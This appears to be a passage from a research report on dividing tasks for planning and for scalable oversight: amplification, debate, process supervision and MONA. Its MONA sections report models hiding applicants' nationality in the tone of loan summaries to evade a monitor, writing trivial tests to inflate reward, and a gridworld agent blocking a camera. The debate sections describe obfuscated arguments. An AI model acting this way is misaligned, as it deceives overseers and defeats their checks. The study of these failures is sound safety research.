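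*StepBench* (2026) tests knowing a procedure and writing one down as separate skills. In some tasks, a model chooses a missing step, reorders shuffled steps or deals with a step from another procedure. In another, it writes the whole procedure from a stated goal. Comparing the results can show whether the simpler tasks predict how well a model writes complete procedures. *StepBench* again measures capability, and the faults in *PRISM* show why it can't replace a test of adherence. A model may recognise that a budget check is missing from a list and still skip the check when it books a ticket.

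The reordering test compares a model's answer with a reference order, which may include constraints the job doesn't require, such as writing a letter before boarding a bus. A model that learns to reproduce reference orders could write the same unnecessary constraints into its own hierarchies.

Whoever writes the structure also has to choose a formalism that can express it. In *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026) compared HTNs with behaviour trees, state machines and business process diagrams as ways to describe a robot's mission. They modelled missions from 11 scenarios and asked experts to review their conclusions. They did not test how well language models use these formalisms, but the differences between the formalisms affect what any author can specify.

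Of the four, only HTNs had built-in preconditions and effects, and they handle planned choices well. For example, a cleaning robot can have one method for an occupied room and another for an empty one. But HTNs couldn't express four of the nine features that Filippone and colleagues looked for: reacting to events, timing, tracking whether a task is running or has failed, and pausing a mission to resume it later. An HTN can't directly express a hospital's instruction to check patients' vital signs every two hours, whereas a business process diagram can use a timer.

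Some of the ten experts who reviewed the HTN results pointed out that engineers handle unexpected events in other ways, such as making a new plan when something goes wrong. That puts part of a robot's behaviour into the software that executes the plan. If that software makes an underwater robot abandon its inspection when a thruster fails, a person or language model checking only the hierarchy will not find that rule.

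## What does this imply for alignment methods that divide up a task?

A reviewer can at least read all of a robot's mission, but nobody can read every line of a large software project or every study behind a transport policy. People therefore can't reliably reward an AI system for doing such work well. Researchers call this the problem of *scalable oversight*, and several of their proposals divide the work until each part is small enough for a person to judge.

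### Who divides the task and who judges the parts

In *iterated amplification*, a person trains a model with the help of copies of that model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the person H and the model X. H receives a question too hard to answer alone, asks copies of X easier subquestions, and combines their answers. X then learns to predict this team's answers, which makes it a better assistant, so the next team can answer harder questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the version where X only imitates the team *imitative amplification*. If H asks three subquestions each time and every round succeeds, then after ten rounds X imitates a tree of people with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 at the bottom level.

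Ought, a research organisation, studied the same idea with human participants and called it *factored cognition*. Each participant worked on a small piece of a problem without seeing the whole.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of H. In one puzzle, a fixed rule rearranges 64 items, and the question is where an item ends up after many repetitions. To find its place after 40 repetitions, the program splits the question into where the item is after 20 and where an item in that place goes after another 20. Models trained this way learned almost as fast as models trained on the right answers. They needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, whereas training on right answers took tens of millions of examples. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide real tasks.

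Jan Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling* in 2018. People train a model to predict how they would rate a result, and use its predictions to reward an agent. If the results are too complex to assess unaided, people first train assistants in the same way to help them. Someone judging a novel might have one assistant summarise the plot and another check the grammar.

*Process supervision* rewards the steps of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. In this method, the model itself divides the task by writing its solution in steps.

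In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue about an answer in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the program.

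| Method | Who divides the task | Who judges the parts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A person, or a model that imitates one | The same person, when combining the answers | A team of copies does better than one copy |
| Recursive reward modelling | The people who need help with the assessment | People, with assistants they have trained | Judging each part is easier than judging the whole |
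| Process supervision | The model that solves the problem | A person or a reward model | The judge can recognise a good step |
| Debate | The debaters | A person, who rules on one small claim | An honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument |

### What does a subquestion ask for?

In an HTN, the name of a compound task guarantees nothing about its result unless someone declares what the task should achieve. Amplification has a similar weakness because H asks subquestions in ordinary language, without a separate definition of a correct answer.

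Christiano and colleagues describe a person who compares two designs for a public transport system and asks copies of X about usefulness, total cost and risks. They count damage to the landscape, disruption and social consequences as part of "total cost", along with the price of building and maintaining the system. A copy that took "total cost" to mean only money would leave out the first three, and the person would receive a plausible figure with no sign that anything was missing.

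They accept that no external standard defines a good answer. X is supposed to learn the standard implicit in how H divides questions and combines answers. If H includes disruption whenever someone asks about total cost, X should learn to include it too. But that requires the training questions to cover every subquestion H may ask, and the system designer must choose those questions.

The puzzles had a better safeguard. In one, the program looks for the shortest route between two points. It asks X for the first stop, then tests whether that stop is next to the starting point. If the test fails, the program returns a question mark instead of an answer. This resembles ChatHTN's verifier tasks. It works because the program can look up which points are neighbours, but there is no similar way to check whether an estimate of total cost is complete.

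Recent work on debate does include a kind of contract. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) requires a rule that combines the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the original claim, and the combined answer must be right whenever all the subanswers are. The rule may reject a correct division that is too hard to verify. This contract resembles the strictest legality criterion for HTN methods, which also tests outcomes.

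Somebody still has to choose the rule for deciding whether a claim is true. In one example, a claim about statistics counts as true if most correct, published papers support it. If a whole field has made the same mistake, but the judge regards its papers as correct, the debaters can count them accurately and still reach a false conclusion.

### A division that hides the mistake

A debater chooses how to divide a claim and gets a reward for winning. It is in the same position as the planner that minimised cost and picked the borrowed car, except that the debater can also invent new methods.

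According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the original 2018 result on debate showed that a judge can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question. These problems include deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution. But the result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

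In 2020, Beth Barnes described what can go wrong without that assumption. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes, and Alice, the first debater, claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob, her opponent, knows she is wrong because a quick test shows that the number is not prime. But to win, he has to pick a range that contains a factor, and no known method finds one in a reasonable time. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either. She divides whichever range he picks into ten more and repeats the claim. Researchers call this kind of argument an *obfuscated argument*. Such arguments also appeared without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

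One remedy, proposed in 2024, is to drop recursion and have the debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. In the software example, they would have to document how every piece of code works. This loses much of the saving in work that made debate attractive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but change Bob's role. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice divides the claim, and Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten ranges contains a factor and neither of them knows which, Bob can give each of her claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. Most of the claims she could pick are true, so his estimate is off by only a tenth. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little by dividing the claim in a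 way that keeps either of them from finding the flaw.

The guarantee has two parts. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, with computing effort not much greater than hers. An honest Alice can always win if she can answer all the subclaims and her division is *stable*. Stability means that if each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

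for some fairly small number ρ. If Alice's argument is true but unstable, she may lose. The researchers defend this as an error on the side of safety, since the protocol can't tell true and false arguments of this kind apart. They also had to correct their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

The proven limit on Bob's work is high in some cases because it contains a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 with three subclaims and about a billion with ten.

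Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol in October 2026. Alice divides her claim into subclaims. Bob can then choose a subclaim to debate further, or win by showing that her division is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose Alice's claim holds if a majority of 99 papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single mistake could overturn the result, and Bob can object.

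If the debate has three such levels, Bob's chance of ending on a false claim is at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. Repeating the debate 293 times gives him a 99 per cent chance of catching Alice at least once. Each debate needs one human judgement at the end, whereas checking everything would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 claims.

The new protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can query but knows nothing else about.

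These results are less useful for plans than for evidence. A claim that many independent studies support can survive a few errors. But an HTN method requires all its subtasks, so one mistake is enough to spoil the plan. For example, a trip with no ticket is unacceptable however well the other steps went. If a job has *q* steps and every step must be right, then ρ = *q* and Bob does no better than someone who checks every step.

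All these guarantees also assume that the judge gets the last small claim right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), five experiments with 507 people showed that debate helped them correct their earlier opinions about scientific and technological discoveries. When weaker language models judged, the effect ranged from a significant improvement to a loss of accuracy, so a developer who replaces the human judge with a weaker model can't count on the same benefit. These experiments measured whether judges reached the right answer, so they don't settle whether trained debaters would divide their claims honestly.

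### Work outside the stated steps

Any extra actions a planner inserts appear in its plan, but a trained model may do something that is not in any of its stated steps.

Amplification isn't designed to prevent this. Dividing a question only produces training data, and the finished model answers in its own way. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than looking at the whole. But a person who approved every division in training has therefore approved a procedure that the finished model probably doesn't follow.

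Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, show how a model can appear to follow a procedure while breaking its main rule. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to decide on invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A second model read everything the first one wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

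After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never mentioned nationality, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without using it. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English applicant with the same figures, it described "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's decisions changed.

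The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. Whatever the cause, inspecting the two steps would not have revealed the violation.

Debate has a similar gap. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that models can argue honestly and within the rules, but still reveal information in the transcript that they should not.

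### Good steps and a bad result

Process supervision, which rewards a model for its individual reasoning steps, is the method most vulnerable to parts that score well separately but fail together. Some language models trained this way have already learned to split simple operations into needless steps. A milder version of the problem appeared in 2021, when OpenAI trained a model to summarise sections of a book and then summarise the summaries, so that people could judge each piece without reading the whole book. The final summaries often read like lists of events. Models can now read a whole book at once, so this example is mainly of historical interest.

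Farquhar and colleagues studied a more serious case, in which an early step makes the check on a later one unreliable. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can go wrong.

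| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct but trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the higher total, and the model did learn to write trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests.

The researchers' remedy is *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. It leaves later rewards out of the calculation and chooses the action with the highest

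*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In the example, both kinds of test earn 1.0, so training gives the model no reason to prefer the trivial ones. In ten training runs, models trained with MONA got a lower measured reward than the others but wrote much better code. In the loan task, they did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

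A third experiment tested longer sequences of actions on a small grid, where an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole. If the intended delivery takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30, the delivery earns 0.9 and the trick earns 1.7, so an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera. An agent trained with MONA didn't learn the trick. However, it needed to plan a few steps ahead to do well, and it could fail to deliver even one box if the overseer's estimates were very inaccurate.

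The robot that left a room by the wrong door needed an accurate value for what came next, which MONA withholds. But the robot's reward for the whole task was correct, so passing it back to earlier steps improved them. If the final reward is faulty, passing it back teaches the earlier steps to exploit the fault.

Another experiment supports this explanation. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of an actual decision, which a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model being trained still learned only from its own step, but it again encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to that tone. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer rather than on how well it turns out.

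Unlike MONA, some of the systems in the earlier section on subtask rewards make step rewards depend on the final result, to stop models from collecting rewards for useless steps. This does little harm when the result is easy to check, as with the answer to a sum, but an overseer who can't check the result reliably has more reason to use MONA.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It could also try to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. Shorter steps are easier to check, but they limit what a model can learn to plan. The researchers expect models trained with MONA to miss good strategies that people don't understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert players first took for a mistake. In January 2025 they did not recommend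 MONA for the systems of the time. Their tests with language models had only two steps, so we don't know how much performance an agent that works for days would lose under MONA.

### Do subgoals protect the rest of the plan?

The failures so far have come from subtasks defined without regard for the rest of the task. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025) that a subgoal, properly understood, already includes a requirement not to wreck the rest of the task.

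Suppose someone wants to bake a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. Once the cake is done, they won't care if the oven melts. But while buying cocoa, they will take care not to break the eggs, because the cake needs them. Buying cocoa is an *instrumental* goal, one that matters only as a means to something else, so it comes with limits that the final goal lacks.

These limits grow in a restaurant. A chef doesn't know what the next customers will order, so it makes sense to keep tools and ingredients usable for many dishes. The other chefs need to know where things are, so it also makes sense to be predictable and keep them informed. Wentworth and Lorell see this as the beginnings of *corrigibility*, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. They suggest that an AI might have no final goal, only instrumental ones. Such an AI would avoid interfering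 with whatever most agents need for most purposes.

The argument describes the limits a good planner should observe when pursuing a subgoal, but the formalisms in this report don't supply them. An HTN author has to add them, for example as causal links. Otherwise, tidying the table may put the delivered cup in the bin. Wentworth and Lorell propose describing the limits mathematically, and training a system alongside many copies of itself to see whether it learns them. Their post reports no experiments.

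Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the comments that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. An agent without that shared aim might turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost any purpose. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the limits belong to the subgoal, not to the agent pursuing it. If the same limits appear in plans for many final goals, an agent that respects them should get on with others, whatever their goals. It might build many robots, but only in ways that didn't disrupt other plans.

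Harms found this clearer but still doubted that limits would be enough, because strict ones leave the agent able to do hardly anything and it will find ways round loose ones. In his view, a corrigible agent avoids this problem because it has a *principal*, a person it can ask when an action looks unusual. Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI systems whose overriding aim is to help designated people guide, correct and control them. The restaurant has no principal unless we add an owner.

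Other commenters gave cases where the limits fail or point the wrong way:

- A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation ruins everyone's immediate plans, but may be serving the restaurant's long-term success.
- In war or law enforcement, interfering with an opponent's plans is the purpose of the subgoal.
- An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else has no practical reason to leave their plans intact.
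- The needs of a kitchen do little to keep it habitable for cockroaches, so humans would have to be among those whose plans count.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) argues that good advice and manipulation can both change what a person wants, with large effects on everything they do later. An agent that only tries to limit its impact on other people's plans can't tell the two apart.

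The bus trip shows how far the duty extends. A traveller going to San Francisco for a meeting will want to arrive on time and keep enough money for a hotel, even if nobody wrote that down. But riding without a ticket doesn't endanger the meeting unless an inspector comes. It harms the bus company, which has no part in the traveller's plan. Wentworth and Lorell admit that a chef devoted to the restaurant might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Only their more ambitious proposal, in which an agent respects what everyone needs, would protect the driver or the bus company, and that proposal faces the most objections.

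### Where the comparison with planning breaks down

Subtasks described in ordinary language have a shared meaning, which HTN task names lack. A language model told to buy a ticket probably knows that passengers should pay before or soon after boarding. Ordinary language can therefore rule out paying late without a separate action for riding. It is less helpful where people disagree about what a phrase means, as with "total cost", or where the wording of a procedure doesn't reveal its purpose.

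The division also happens during the work. In amplification, H reads the first answer before asking the next question. If a cost estimate leaves out disruption, H can ask about it, whereas an HTN author has to foresee the omission. But nobody can inspect the methods in advance. For a totally ordered HTN, a program can compute what a compound task guarantees. There are no such guarantees for questions H hasn't asked yet, and a reviewer can only sample the divisions that H or a debater has already made.

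Another difference is that most of this research concerns questions, not actions. A wrong subanswer can mislead H, but H can discard it and ask again. An agent that books tickets or throws away a cup may not be able to undo a mistake. MONA's camera experiment is closer to planning in this respect, because an early action changed what the overseer could see later.

Unlike planning, debate also gives someone a reason to look for omissions. In the bus example, the author had to notice unaided that a passenger might pay just before arrival. An opposing debater who wins by finding faults could point this out, and the judge might recognise the fault without having thought of it. But the judge has to be asked whether the author would accept the trip, in which case the late payer should lose. If the judge is asked instead whether the passenger followed the written method, the late payer wins, because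 the method allows paying just before arrival.
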